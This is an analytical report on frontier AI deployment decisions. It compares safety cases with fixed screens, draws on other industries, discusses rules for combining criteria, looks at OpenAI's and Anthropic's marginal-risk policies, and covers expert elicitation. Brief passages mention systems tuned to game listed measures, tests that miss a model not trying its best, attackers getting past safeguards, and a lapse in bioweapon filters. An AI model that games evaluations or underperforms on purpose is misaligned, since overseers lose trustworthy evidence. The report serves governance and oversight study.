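| Unknown risks | Misses what the list omits, but brings in people with different knowledge | Reviewers look for doubts, mostly within the scope of the claim |
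| Cost and time | Low for documents and standard tests, high for field studies | High, because specialists have to study each argument |
| Comparability | Good, since every system faces the same questions | Poor, since developers choose their own claims and arguments |
| Ease of gaming | A developer can train or tune a system to meet the listed measures | A developer can narrow the claim or write persuasively around a gap |
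| How long a result lasts | Until it expires or a listed change occurs | Until a premise stops being true, provided someone keeps checking |

The cost of either method depends heavily on how much testing it requires. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones only if the results are unclear or worrying. Its examples are three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. HonestCyberEval shows the model which pieces of code contain the flaws. A model that fails even then is unlikely to succeed in real conditions, but success proves little because the task is much easier than a real attack. BountyBench is closer to the work of human experts and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to be the most expensive. Starting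 with the cheap test would save less on the most capable models, because they would usually pass it and need the other tests anyway.

Fixed questions are most useful when the systems are alike. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* makes this point about US nuclear submarines, which belong to one organisation and come in only a few classes. Detailed common rules suit them better than they suit offshore oil platforms, which have many operators and often have unique designs. Frontier models are similar enough to take the same capability tests, but their uses vary at least as much as oil platforms do. This favours fixed questions about the model and a separate argument about each high-stakes use.

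Some researchers propose turning successful safety-case arguments into fixed standards so that safety cases are easier to compare. Feakins and colleagues object that a standard is rigid, whereas a safety case should change with the system. For example, if the coding agent's developer replaced the underlying model after three months, the estimate of one dangerous fault in 10,000 changes would no longer be reliable. A one-year certificate would still be in force unless replacing the model ended it automatically.

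### Whether safety cases can handle ill-defined risks

The main doubt about safety cases is that they lose value when risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, raised this concern in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), and Ziosi and colleagues take it up. Engineers designed the method for mature technology, and it cannot rule out risks that nobody has identified. A well-written case for a frontier model could therefore give decision-makers a false sense of safety, especially about rare but severe failures.

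The hospital agent is a favourable case for the method, because people understand how a software fault can lead to a wrong dose. A developer releasing a general chatbot to 100 million people would have to deal with far more ways the system could cause harm, some of which nobody can describe well enough to estimate.

Leveson also worries about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Safety cases are prone to it because their writers start from the claim that the system is safe. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that writing a safety case without this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible.

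Defenders reply that the process should force people to look for reasons the system may be unsafe. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) proposes that authors stop after each level of the argument, list the ways it could be wrong, and deal with them before continuing. An independent reviewer then examines the case, and the authors update it as the system or its use changes. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends giving both employees and outsiders the explicit job of finding flaws in the developer's reasoning. According to Wilkinson, the regulator has this role in British and Australian offshore regulation.

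Wilkinson also rejects Leveson's statement that offshore oil and some other industries using safety cases had much higher accident rates. He found no source for it in her paper and says that published North Sea data do not support it. He adds that following fixed rules, like making a safety case, does not prove that a system is safe.

These replies address bias better than they address ill-defined risks. A determined critic can correct for an author's optimism, but can raise only the doubts that he or she has thought of. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) describes the McDermid Square, a model in which the argument and evidence need to be more extensive as the problem and the solution become less familiar. Frontier AI is unfamiliar in both respects, so decision-makers need a thorough argument when developers are least able to provide one. It seems sensible to limit a safety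 case to harms that people can model reasonably well, and to state which harms it leaves out.

### Whether screens become box-ticking

The corresponding concern about screens is that people tick the boxes without explaining why the evidence is good enough. In *Safety Cases for Certification*, Rushby observes that certification standards usually specify what evidence to produce but leave the claims and arguments implicit, which makes it hard to tell whether the evidence meets the standard's purpose. His example is a measure of how thoroughly tests exercise the decisions in a program. A high score might mean that the tests or the original requirements were good, and the standard does not make clear which of these the score is supposed to show.

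In the hospital example, "an engineer approves each change" is a box of this kind. Its purpose could be to catch wrong doses, to keep malicious code out, or to make someone legally responsible. A quick approval might make someone legally responsible while doing almost nothing to catch wrong doses or keep malicious code out.

Supporters can reply that experts already made the argument when they set the standard. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* describes how professional and regulatory bodies debate what evidence a standard should require. In effect, these bodies construct a generic safety case for a whole class of systems, though they generally do not write it down. The developer of an ordinary system benefits from their reasoning without repeating it.

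A broad screen works well while new systems resemble the ones the experts had in mind when they designed it. If they assumed that people would write the tests, the checkbox for testing would lose much of its value once an agent began writing them. A screen should therefore record the reason for each criterion, so that assessors can tell when that reason no longer applies.

### Evidence from other industries

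#### The Nimrod aircraft

The best-known failure of a safety case involved Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire in flight over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. All 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the aircraft's safety case, according to *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave's 2009 report for the British government. The defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000 (*Normalisation of Deviance*, London Review of Books). Haddon-Cave found that the case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers.

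Haddon-Cave found that people treated the Nimrod's safety case as paperwork because of a widespread belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his conclusion that a careful case would have identified the fire risk and avoided the loss. Both critics and defenders of safety cases can use this finding, since the method failed in practice but might have worked if people had applied it properly.

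The review examined one accident in depth, so it can explain how a safety case fails but not how often. It also relied on hindsight. Investigators who already know that fuel reached a hot pipe can more easily believe that careful authors would have found the danger. The more useful finding for frontier AI is that neither a long process nor an independent adviser overcame the assumption that the system was safe. A company could easily make the same assumption about a model because the previous one had caused no disasters.

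The British government kept using safety cases. It accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, according to the UK Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years On from Haddon-Cave* (2014), but rejected his proposal to rename safety cases "risk cases".

#### Oil platforms and hospitals

Evidence from offshore oil is more favourable. Britain introduced safety cases for platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988. In 2003, the consultancy Vectra reviewed the literature on the perceived benefits and drawbacks of the new regime. According to Wilkinson, the review found good support for the view that safety cases improved the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never thought about their operations in such a structured way. Views on safety culture were mixed, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost.

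This was a review of perceived benefits, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison of accident rates. Such a comparison would be difficult, because major accidents are rare and many other things affect them. Finding more hazards is still worthwhile if the company then addresses them.

Liberati, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?*, used data from a mixed-methods evaluation at several sites to study the first documented attempt to apply safety cases to clinical pathways, the sequences of care that patients go through. Patient Safety Learning's 2023 summary, which has the same title, says that people involved saw potential value in the method but that transferring it from other industries proved very difficult. Frontier AI developers are attempting a similar transfer.

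#### How strong the evidence is

In 2020, Habli and colleagues reviewed the research on safety cases and judged the evidence for their value weak. The main study of their effectiveness relied on earlier literature and on interviews in which people reported their own experiences. Accounts of large projects that used safety cases were little more than detailed anecdotes. The admission is notable because all three authors work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the method. Hawkins' reply to the critics and the paper by Feakins and colleagues also came from York, so the defence of safety cases comes from fewer independent sources than it may seem.

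The evidence for broad screens is also thin. The experiment with impact assessment cards did not test deployment decisions. Evidence about fixed safety rules in other industries would be only partly relevant, because those rules mostly cover technical hazards and leave out the economic and political questions that distinguish a broad screen.

### Using a safety case within a wider screen

The two methods can work together if a safety case supplies the technical part of the screen. Offshore oil regulation offers a precedent. Lord Cullen, who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, recommended both fixed rules and goals that companies could meet in their own way, and Britain adopted both. An operator must follow rules about what its safety case contains, but it chooses the arguments.

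For the hospital agent, a combined assessment could work as follows:

1. The developer writes one description of the deployment, covering the model, its tools, the 40 suppliers and the hospitals they serve. Everyone uses this description, so that the lawyers and the safety reviewers do not assess different products.
2. Assessors begin with legal bans and cheap capability tests. If the law forbids the deployment, nobody needs to spend months on a safety case.
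3. The developer submits a safety case for the technical criterion, and outside reviewers try to defeat it.
4. Specialists assess the legal, economic, political and social criteria. For each one they write a short explanation of why the evidence is good enough, which reduces the risk of box-ticking.
5. The two groups exchange findings and check whether any condition weakens an argument elsewhere.
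6. They agree which changes would reopen the assessment, such as a new model or permission to make changes without an engineer's approval.

The fifth step may be the most valuable, because a condition that solves one problem can cause another. Suppose the developer plans to withdraw the agent on the day it discovers a dangerous fault. The political criterion required six months' notice of withdrawal, so the notice period needs an exception for emergencies. An emergency withdrawal would also be safe only if the suppliers still had engineers who could repair the code, so the economic condition about staffing becomes a safety requirement too.

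Removing patient data from the error logs could cause a similar problem. If the developer relied on those logs to detect wrong doses after release, it might no longer have the information to do so. The developer could instead ask the hospitals to check the doses themselves and send back only a count of errors.

Hawkins offers a practical way to divide the work between the developer and the suppliers. He separates the argument that the system reduces risk from the argument that people can trust the evidence, and puts claims about day-to-day operation in a third, linked argument. The agent's developer could state the operational claims it relies on, such as "an engineer who did not use the agent tests every dose calculation". Each supplier would then provide evidence for those claims and could reuse it in its own clinical safety case.

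A combined assessment would cost more than either method alone, at least for the first release. It makes most sense for deployments that could cause serious harm and affect many people outside the company. For a minor tool, a short screen would usually be enough. Combining the methods also does not solve the problem of ill-defined risks, although involving more kinds of specialists may help people notice some of them.

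### A study that could compare the methods

Habli and colleagues outline a study of aviation software that could serve as a model. Some teams would write a structured safety case, others would keep a detailed log of hazards, and others would produce the documents the existing software standard requires. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to find out how well each team understood and controlled the ways software could cause harm. They would then count software-related safety events over five years of operation.

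The authors expect the effect of a more rigorous argument to depend on how familiar the system is. It might make little difference for software that controls an aircraft's wheel brakes, but reduce accidents involving software that steers an unmanned aircraft on the ground. They acknowledge that a study to test this would be expensive, and consider observing real projects more practical.

Comparing the two methods by counting serious accidents would take far too long for frontier AI. If one deployment in 1,000 led to a serious accident under one method and half as many did under the other, researchers would need about 47,000 deployments per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

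Researchers could compare the methods much sooner by planting flaws in realistic deployment files. They would randomly assign teams to use capability tests and safeguards alone, a safety-case review, a broad screen, or the combined method. Every team would get the same budget, since money spent on one safety activity is not available for another. If one method found 50% of the flaws and another found 70%, about 90 planted flaws per method would be enough to detect the difference, assuming teams found each flaw independently. The study would need more than that, because a team that finds one flaw in a file is more likely to find the others.

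The flaws planted in the files should include gaps in the technical argument as well as legal, economic, political and social problems, so that the choice of flaws doesn't decide which method wins. Some files should contain no planted flaw, to show how often each method blocks a release without good reason. The deployments should range from familiar to novel.

Researchers cannot use planted flaws to measure how well a method deals with risks that nobody has thought of, because they have to think of each flaw before planting it. To measure that, they would also need to follow real deployments for several years and check whether the original assessment had mentioned the cause of each later problem. Developers would have to give the researchers access to their assessments, including those for releases they cancelled.

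## Whether strength on one criterion can offset weakness on another

A decision-maker who uses several criteria needs a rule for combining the results into one decision. Under a compensatory rule, a good result on one criterion can make up for a bad result on another. A company that says the benefits of a release justify its risks is using a compensatory rule, often without having written one down. If a system fails a veto criterion, it should not be deployed, whatever its other results.

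Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' safety frameworks tend to judge each risk separately and often leave out how to combine them. The researchers leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

### Weighted sums, floors and two-stage rules

The simplest compensatory rule is a weighted sum. Assessors score the system on each criterion, multiply each score by a weight that reflects the criterion's importance, and add the results. With five criteria, the total is

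S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where each x is a score, each w is a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The system passes if S reaches a bar that the decision-maker has chosen.

A veto rule sets a floor, f, for each criterion. The system passes only if

xᵢ ≥ fᵢ for every criterion i

so one score below its floor is enough to stop it. Legal bans already work like this, since no economic benefit makes a banned use lawful.

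A two-stage rule applies the floors first and calculates S only for the systems that clear all of them. The decision-maker can then rank those systems by S or require a minimum S. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) proposes a rule of this kind. Decision-makers would exclude any use of AI that fails minimum constraints on rights, then compare the remaining options on performance and governance. The paper is conceptual and reports no test of the rule.

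### A worked example

Suppose assessors score two systems from 0 to 100 on each criterion, with higher scores meaning better results. The numbers are invented.

| Criterion | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 40 | 75 |
| Legal | 85 | 70 |
| Economic | 95 | 65 |
| Political | 70 | 70 |
| Social | 75 | 70 |

With equal weights of 0.2, A scores 73 and B scores 70, so both pass a bar of 70. A passes even though its technical score is only 40, which might mean that attackers regularly get past its safeguards. That score could fall to 25 and A would still pass.

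Giving the technical criterion a weight of 0.4, and the others 0.15 each, changes the result:

- A: 0.4 × 40 + 0.15 × (85 + 95 + 70 + 75) = 64.75
- B: 0.4 × 75 + 0.15 × (70 + 65 + 70 + 70) = 71.25

Now only B passes. Much smaller changes in the weights can also change the outcome. If the other four criteria share the remaining weight equally, B passes only when the technical weight is at least 0.2, and A passes only when it is below about 0.27. Raising the technical weight from 0.19 to 0.28 would therefore change the result from A alone passing to B alone passing. It is hard to imagine evidence that a panel could use to determine which of these weights is right, so anyone who sets them after seeing the scores can choose which system passes.

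Penalising low scores more heavily does not necessarily stop a system with a serious weakness from passing. The geometric mean multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, so one very low score reduces the result more than it would in an ordinary average. Here the geometric mean is 70.1 for A and 69.9 for B. With a threshold of 70, A would pass despite its weak safeguards and B would fail.

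If the minimum score on every criterion is 60, A fails because of its technical score. B passes, since its lowest score is 65. The weights don't affect either result.

However, B's technical score is only an estimate. If it is uncertain by 20 points, the true score could be as low as 55, which is below the floor. A decision-maker who requires the lower bound to meet the floor would approve neither system. The obvious next step for B is more testing. If that confirmed the score of 75 and cut the uncertainty to 15 points or less, B would pass. A needs better safeguards because even its central estimate is below the floor.

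### How floors and averages work in practice

Real test results show the same problem with averages. *DeepSight* (2026), a toolkit for testing the safety of language models, compared 14 models on nine kinds of frontier risk. Their overall scores spanned only about 13 percentage points, but some models with top overall scores showed critical risks of particular kinds. The models averaged 95% or more on two of the nine kinds, and tests that easy raise the overall average but do little to help identify which model is more dangerous.

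A small-scale version of a two-stage rule is already in commercial use. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte et al., 2026) describes a tool for deciding whether to release a new version of a system that answers questions from a company's own documents. The tool has four verdicts: promote, manual review, block and not evaluable. It blocks any release that fails one of a fixed list of critical checks, such as one for leaked personal data, even if someone has mistakenly set that check to "observe only". Missing evidence can never lead to a verdict of "promote".

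The tool also compares the new version with the old one. It calculates

ρ = P(p_new < p_old − δ)

where p is the share of test cases a version passes and δ is the smallest decline that matters, by default 3 percentage points. So ρ is the probability that the new version is meaningfully worse. The tool blocks the release if ρ is at least 0.8 and sends it to a person if ρ is at least 0.5. A version with a 45% chance of being meaningfully worse would therefore get through this check. That may be tolerable for a document assistant, but a developer worried about biological weapons would need a much lower limit.

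In simulations where the new version was worse, the tool's more careful setting for combining evidence still promoted it 22% to 35% of the time, compared with 29% to 42% for a simpler rule.

A floor also works only if the score it applies to is reliable. The tool relies partly on another language model to judge whether answers match the documents. Zeloni and colleagues found that a cheap judge model always returned its scores in the correct format but was barely better than chance at spotting unsupported answers. They therefore require judges to be checked against human labels before their scores can block anything.

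Each added veto raises the chance of rejecting a safe and useful system by mistake. Suppose such a system has a 10% chance of wrongly failing each criterion, and the mistakes are independent. It would pass all five criteria only 59% of the time, and with 20 criteria it would pass about 12% of the time. This is a strong reason to reserve vetoes for serious harms and leave the other criteria to the comparison that follows.

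### The case for weighing benefits

Refusing to deploy a system also withholds its benefits. People may die or lose money while a model that could help doctors diagnose disease or engineers repair software awaits approval. A rule based only on the harm a system could do ignores these losses and sets the same limit for a medical breakthrough as for a trivial chatbot.

Anthropic's policy requires the company to explain in its regular Risk Reports whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks, and why, but does not specify how to compare them. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists benefits of the company's operating at the frontier, including especially beneficial uses of AI and informing the world about the technology. Even if the company delivers these benefits, they are very hard to compare with a risk of mass casualties, and in making the comparison Anthropic is also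 judging the value of its own existence.

The comparison depends heavily on the estimate of risk, as an invented example shows. Suppose a medical model would prevent 200 deaths a year, but releasing it would create a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an incident that kills 100,000 people. That is an expected 10 deaths a year, far fewer than the model would prevent. Waiting three months for a better safeguard would mean about 50 deaths that the model could have prevented. If the safeguard cut the chance of an incident to a tenth, it would prevent nine expected deaths a year and take over five years to make up for the wait.

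Now suppose the true chance is 1 in 100. The expected toll is then 1,000 deaths a year, so releasing the model without the safeguard would do more harm than good from the start, and the developer should wait. People who disagree about the release may agree about the value of the medical benefits and differ only about this probability, which nobody can currently estimate well.

Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions like this, because the uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to quantify. One alternative is Robust Decision Making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. They test each option against many possible futures instead of relying on one forecast. Releasing the medical model immediately does well in one of the futures above and very badly in the other. Offering it only to vetted hospitals might keep most of the benefit while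 denying access to most attackers, so it could be acceptable in both. Nobody has tested the method much on frontier AI.

### The case against trading safety or rights for profit

System A's economic score of 95 might consist largely of profit for its developer. Under equal weights, that profit would help make up for safeguards that fail to protect other people. The people at risk would not share the profit, and nobody would have asked for their consent.

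Public benefit is a better argument than profit, but the people who benefit may not be the people who are harmed. Ahn gives the example of a model that becomes more accurate overall by making more errors for a small group. Suppose an automated welfare system makes mistakes in 5% of cases. A new version cuts this to 4% for most applicants but raises it to 15% for a minority who make up 5% of the total. The overall error rate falls to 4.55%, so the new version is better on average, but the minority would suffer three times as many mistakes as before. Ahn argues that maximising total benefit must have a limit where fundamental rights are at issue.

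A defender of weighing could reply that almost any useful technology imposes some risk on people who do not benefit from it, so an absolute veto would stop all such technologies. This is a good objection to a floor of zero risk, but a weaker one to a floor that allows a small, stated risk and stops anything above it.

It seems best to consider benefits when setting the floors, before anyone knows how a particular model scores. For example, a regulator could decide that society will accept more risk from medical AI than from entertainment. After that, a developer should not be able to use a high economic score to make up for missing a floor.

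### Rules from other industries

#### As low as reasonably practicable

The British rule that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) divides them into three bands. Risks above an upper limit are intolerable and normally cannot continue, whatever the benefits. Risks below a lower limit are broadly acceptable. The operator must keep reducing risks between the two limits until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

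In the middle band, cost counts, but the test is weighted toward safety. Suppose a monitoring system would prevent $1 million of expected harm a year and cost $3 million a year to run. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it. But if the regulator regards only costs above ten times the benefit as grossly disproportionate, the company must install it.

ALARP is therefore close to a two-stage rule, with the upper limit as a veto. For frontier AI, it is hard to decide which band a model is in, because that requires a risk estimate. Even without one, a reviewer can use the principle to ask why the developer has not adopted a cheap safeguard that a competitor already uses.

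#### Globally at least equivalent

Under the "globally at least equivalent" (GALE) principle, a change that increases one risk may be acceptable if it reduces other risks by at least as much. For instance, a developer might allow its model to discuss more software flaws if doing so helped defenders prevent more attacks than it enabled.

GALE is compensatory, but only a reduction in one risk can offset an increase in another, so A's profits could not make up for its weak safeguards. Even when the total risk falls, some people may become less safe, as when a change protects large banks but exposes small clinics. Cyberattacks, privacy violations and losses of public trust also have no obvious common unit, and Ziosi and colleagues doubt whether existing methods for adding up risks will work for harms this different.

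#### Drug regulation

Drug regulators openly accept serious risks in return for benefits. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) organises its assessments around four topics: the condition the drug treats, existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how to manage them. These topics structure the FDA's judgement, but it has no standard formula for turning them into a score. A dangerous side effect may be acceptable in a drug for an otherwise fatal cancer but not in one for mild headaches.

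Natalizumab, a treatment for multiple sclerosis, shows how restricting a product's use can change whether its benefits outweigh its risks. Its makers suspended sales in February 2005 after some patients developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. The FDA allowed it back on the market in 2006 under a programme that restricted who could prescribe and receive it. The infection was still a danger, but the drug's benefits justified keeping it available to patients who had few good alternatives and accepted the risk.

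This precedent supports weighing benefits, but it only partly applies to frontier AI. The patient who takes a drug receives the benefit, bears most of the risk, and can refuse the treatment. A hospital hit by a cyberattack may never have used the model that helped the attacker. Drug regulators also have clinical trials that measure benefits and common side effects in the same people, and the manufacturer does not make the final decision.

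### Whether rivals' conduct may lower the bar

Companies sometimes argue that a release adds little danger because a rival already offers something similar. This argument concerns marginal risk, the increase over a baseline, and is most convincing when anyone can already download an equally capable open-weight model. Withholding another model with the same dangerous ability would then deprive honest users of its benefits and might barely slow an attacker.

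A comparable rule in the European transport industry requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the best existing one. This works well when the existing system is acceptably safe, but if existing AI models are already too dangerous, matching them doesn't make a new model safe enough to deploy.

Koessler and colleagues generally favour marginal limits where AI worsens an existing risk, but they want companies to express the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They also warn against counting the systems that rivals are expected to release. If two companies each assume that the other will release a dangerous model, each can claim that its own adds almost no risk. Both then release their models, and each helps create the danger it treated as inevitable.

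#### OpenAI's adjustment clause

The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to change the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust its safeguards only if:

- it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
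- it publicly acknowledges the change; and
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI reasons that a careless rival could raise the risk to the whole world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can help. The conditions are meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and they make the exception narrower than a general right to match competitors.

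The requirement to remain more protective than the other developer gives little protection if that developer has hardly any safeguards. Suppose OpenAI blocks 95% of dangerous requests and a rival blocks 20%. OpenAI could drop to 30% and still be more protective. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI assesses that risk itself.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models in its ordinary decisions about whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not apply the clause's conditions to these decisions, so a rival's conduct could influence one without any public announcement.

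#### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels had implicitly required the automatic pause that the company dropped in February 2026, according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pause was a collective action problem. Its old policy promised to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other companies did, but the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful company becomes less able to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

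Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement of the change. It was unsure whether models had crossed the thresholds, which made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. A long laboratory study of biological risk did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Government action on safety had been slow. Some of the strongest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

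Anthropic says it could have defined its future safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company told Business Insider it made the decision because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's policy still contains some commitments to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

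| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument | Delay as needed until Anthropic's protections match or exceed theirs |
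| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

The table includes no commitment to delay when the race is close and at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation that originally worried Anthropic. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

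If Anthropic relies heavily on a marginal-risk argument to go ahead while the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to promote regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

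OpenAI must confirm that a rival is careless before it may lower its safeguards, so it keeps the stricter rule when it is unsure. Anthropic's commitments to delay apply only when it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and without that evidence it is free to continue. OpenAI's approach handles this uncertainty more safely, because companies usually know little about their rivals' unreleased models.

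#### The critics' replies

The blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. Karnofsky answers that the company had always kept the right to revise its policy. That addresses whether the change was allowed, but it is a weaker response to someone who took a job or supported the company because of the promise. The change also makes later promises less useful, since rivals and governments have more reason to expect another revision when a commitment becomes hard to keep.

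Critics can also question whether Anthropic's comparison with competitors would be reliable. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* estimates that roughly 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, and the gap is not evidence that anyone misused the models. But a company that can go eleven months with such a gap in its safeguards should be cautious about claiming that they are better than a competitor's.

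In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) approves of the August report's coverage of both absolute and marginal risk. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an external review, and thezvi recommends that it do so next time.

#### What would settle the dispute

Much of the disagreement is about what happens if one careful company pauses alone. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 5% if every company continues. If the careful company pauses, its models stop adding to the danger, which might reduce the figure to 4%. But if the pause also ends safety research that its rivals would have copied, the figure might instead rise to 6%. Anthropic's argument requires something like the second result. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

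Researchers could get some of the missing evidence by giving one group of testers a rival's model and another group both that model and the new one, then comparing how far each group gets with a dangerous task. If the second group did no better, the claim that the new model adds little risk would be much stronger. The study would have to use the safeguards that real users face, and independent testers would need access to both companies' systems.

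It would also help to track what rivals do after one company holds back. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy, which suggests that one company's example can influence others. But a company gives up much less by publishing a framework than by stopping a release, so Anthropic's pause on new general releases, which began on 30 November 2026, is a more demanding test. The case for acting alone will look better if competitors also slow down or strengthen their safeguards, while Anthropic's February argument will look stronger if they speed up and take its customers. One pause will not be conclusive, since competitors may have other reasons for changing their plans.

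No experiment can settle whether a company may expose people to a serious risk because somebody else would have done so anyway. The answer depends partly on whether one thinks a developer is responsible for the total danger in the world or only for the danger it creates. A regulator could make the question less pressing by applying the same minimum standards to every frontier developer. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and which arguments are good enough.

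## How expert judgement is combined with evaluation results

A minimum safety score, a comparison of benefits with risks, and a claim that a release adds little danger all depend on an estimate of how likely harm is. Tests do not provide that estimate, and there is little history to base it on, so someone has to use judgement. Researchers have begun to borrow a method from nuclear power and other industries called structured expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for collecting and combining experts' numerical estimates and reasons.

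### From a test score to a chance of harm

A model that solves 60% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark does not have a 60% chance of causing harm, and nobody can work out the real chance from the score alone. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the risk from misuse into four factors:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

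Suppose 100 gangs each attempt 20 attacks a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected harm is $50 million a year. A benchmark score is most relevant to the chance of success, though a better model might also attract more gangs or let each gang attack more often. Errors in the factors multiply, so if experts set all four 50% too high, the total is about five times too high.

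Judgement enters at four points:

- Threat model. Analysts choose which attacks to consider and which steps each attack needs. To keep their models simple, Murray and colleagues leave out any allowance for routes to success that nobody has listed.
- Test quality. Someone has to judge whether the testers gave the model good tools, whether it had seen the answers before and whether it tried its best.
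- Real-world conditions. Benchmark tasks are tidy and self-contained. A real attacker has to combine many steps while defenders try to stop the attack.
- Safeguard strength. A red team's results show how far that team got. Analysts still have to judge how many real attackers would do better.

### What a clean test leaves

An example with invented numbers helps show the effect of test quality. Suppose experts think a new model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous capability, and the model passes a developer's test that wrongly raises the alarm for 10% of models without the capability.

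Among 1,000 models like this one, about 100 would have the capability and 900 would not, and 810 of the 900 would pass the test. If the test detects the capability 80% of the time, 20 dangerous models would also pass, making up 2.4% of the 830 that pass. If it detects the capability only 40% of the time, 60 dangerous models would pass, making up 6.9% of the 870 that pass.

| Detection rate | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance that a model that passes is dangerous |
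|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
| 40% | 60 | 810 | 6.9% |

If the developer's limit were 5%, the same clean result would allow it to release the system in one case but not in the other. Testers rarely know the detection rate, because measuring it requires models known to have the capability, so in practice an expert estimates it.

The starting figure of 10% is a judgement as well. If experts had started from 30%, a clean result on the better test would leave 8.7%, which is above the limit.

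A second clean result helps only if the second test would miss problems for different reasons than the first. Two independent tests that each detect 80% of cases would lower the original 2.4% to about 0.5%. Repeating the first test with the same poor tools might hardly change that figure.

All these figures are for the chance that the capability exists, which is only one part of an estimate of harm.

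### The IDEA protocol

Most structured elicitation descends from the Delphi method. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed it in the 1950s (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026, *Scalable Delphi*). In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) strongly recommends the technique to AI developers, as one of several to use together.

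The studies of AI risk below use a modified version called IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Researchers have also used it in environmental risk assessment and political science.

1. Investigate. Each expert reads the same material and answers alone. For every quantity, the expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. One expert might say "between 20% and 55%, probably 30%, and I am 70% sure of the range".
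2. Discuss. The experts see one another's answers and reasons and talk them over with a facilitator. They share evidence and clear up differences in how they read the question. They do not have to agree.
3. Estimate. Each expert answers again, alone.
4. Aggregate. An analyst combines the second set of answers mathematically.

The four-part question is meant to reduce overconfidence. Experts who have to consider both extremes may notice possibilities they would miss if asked only for a best guess. They also choose their own level of confidence instead of having to give a range for a fixed level, such as 90%.

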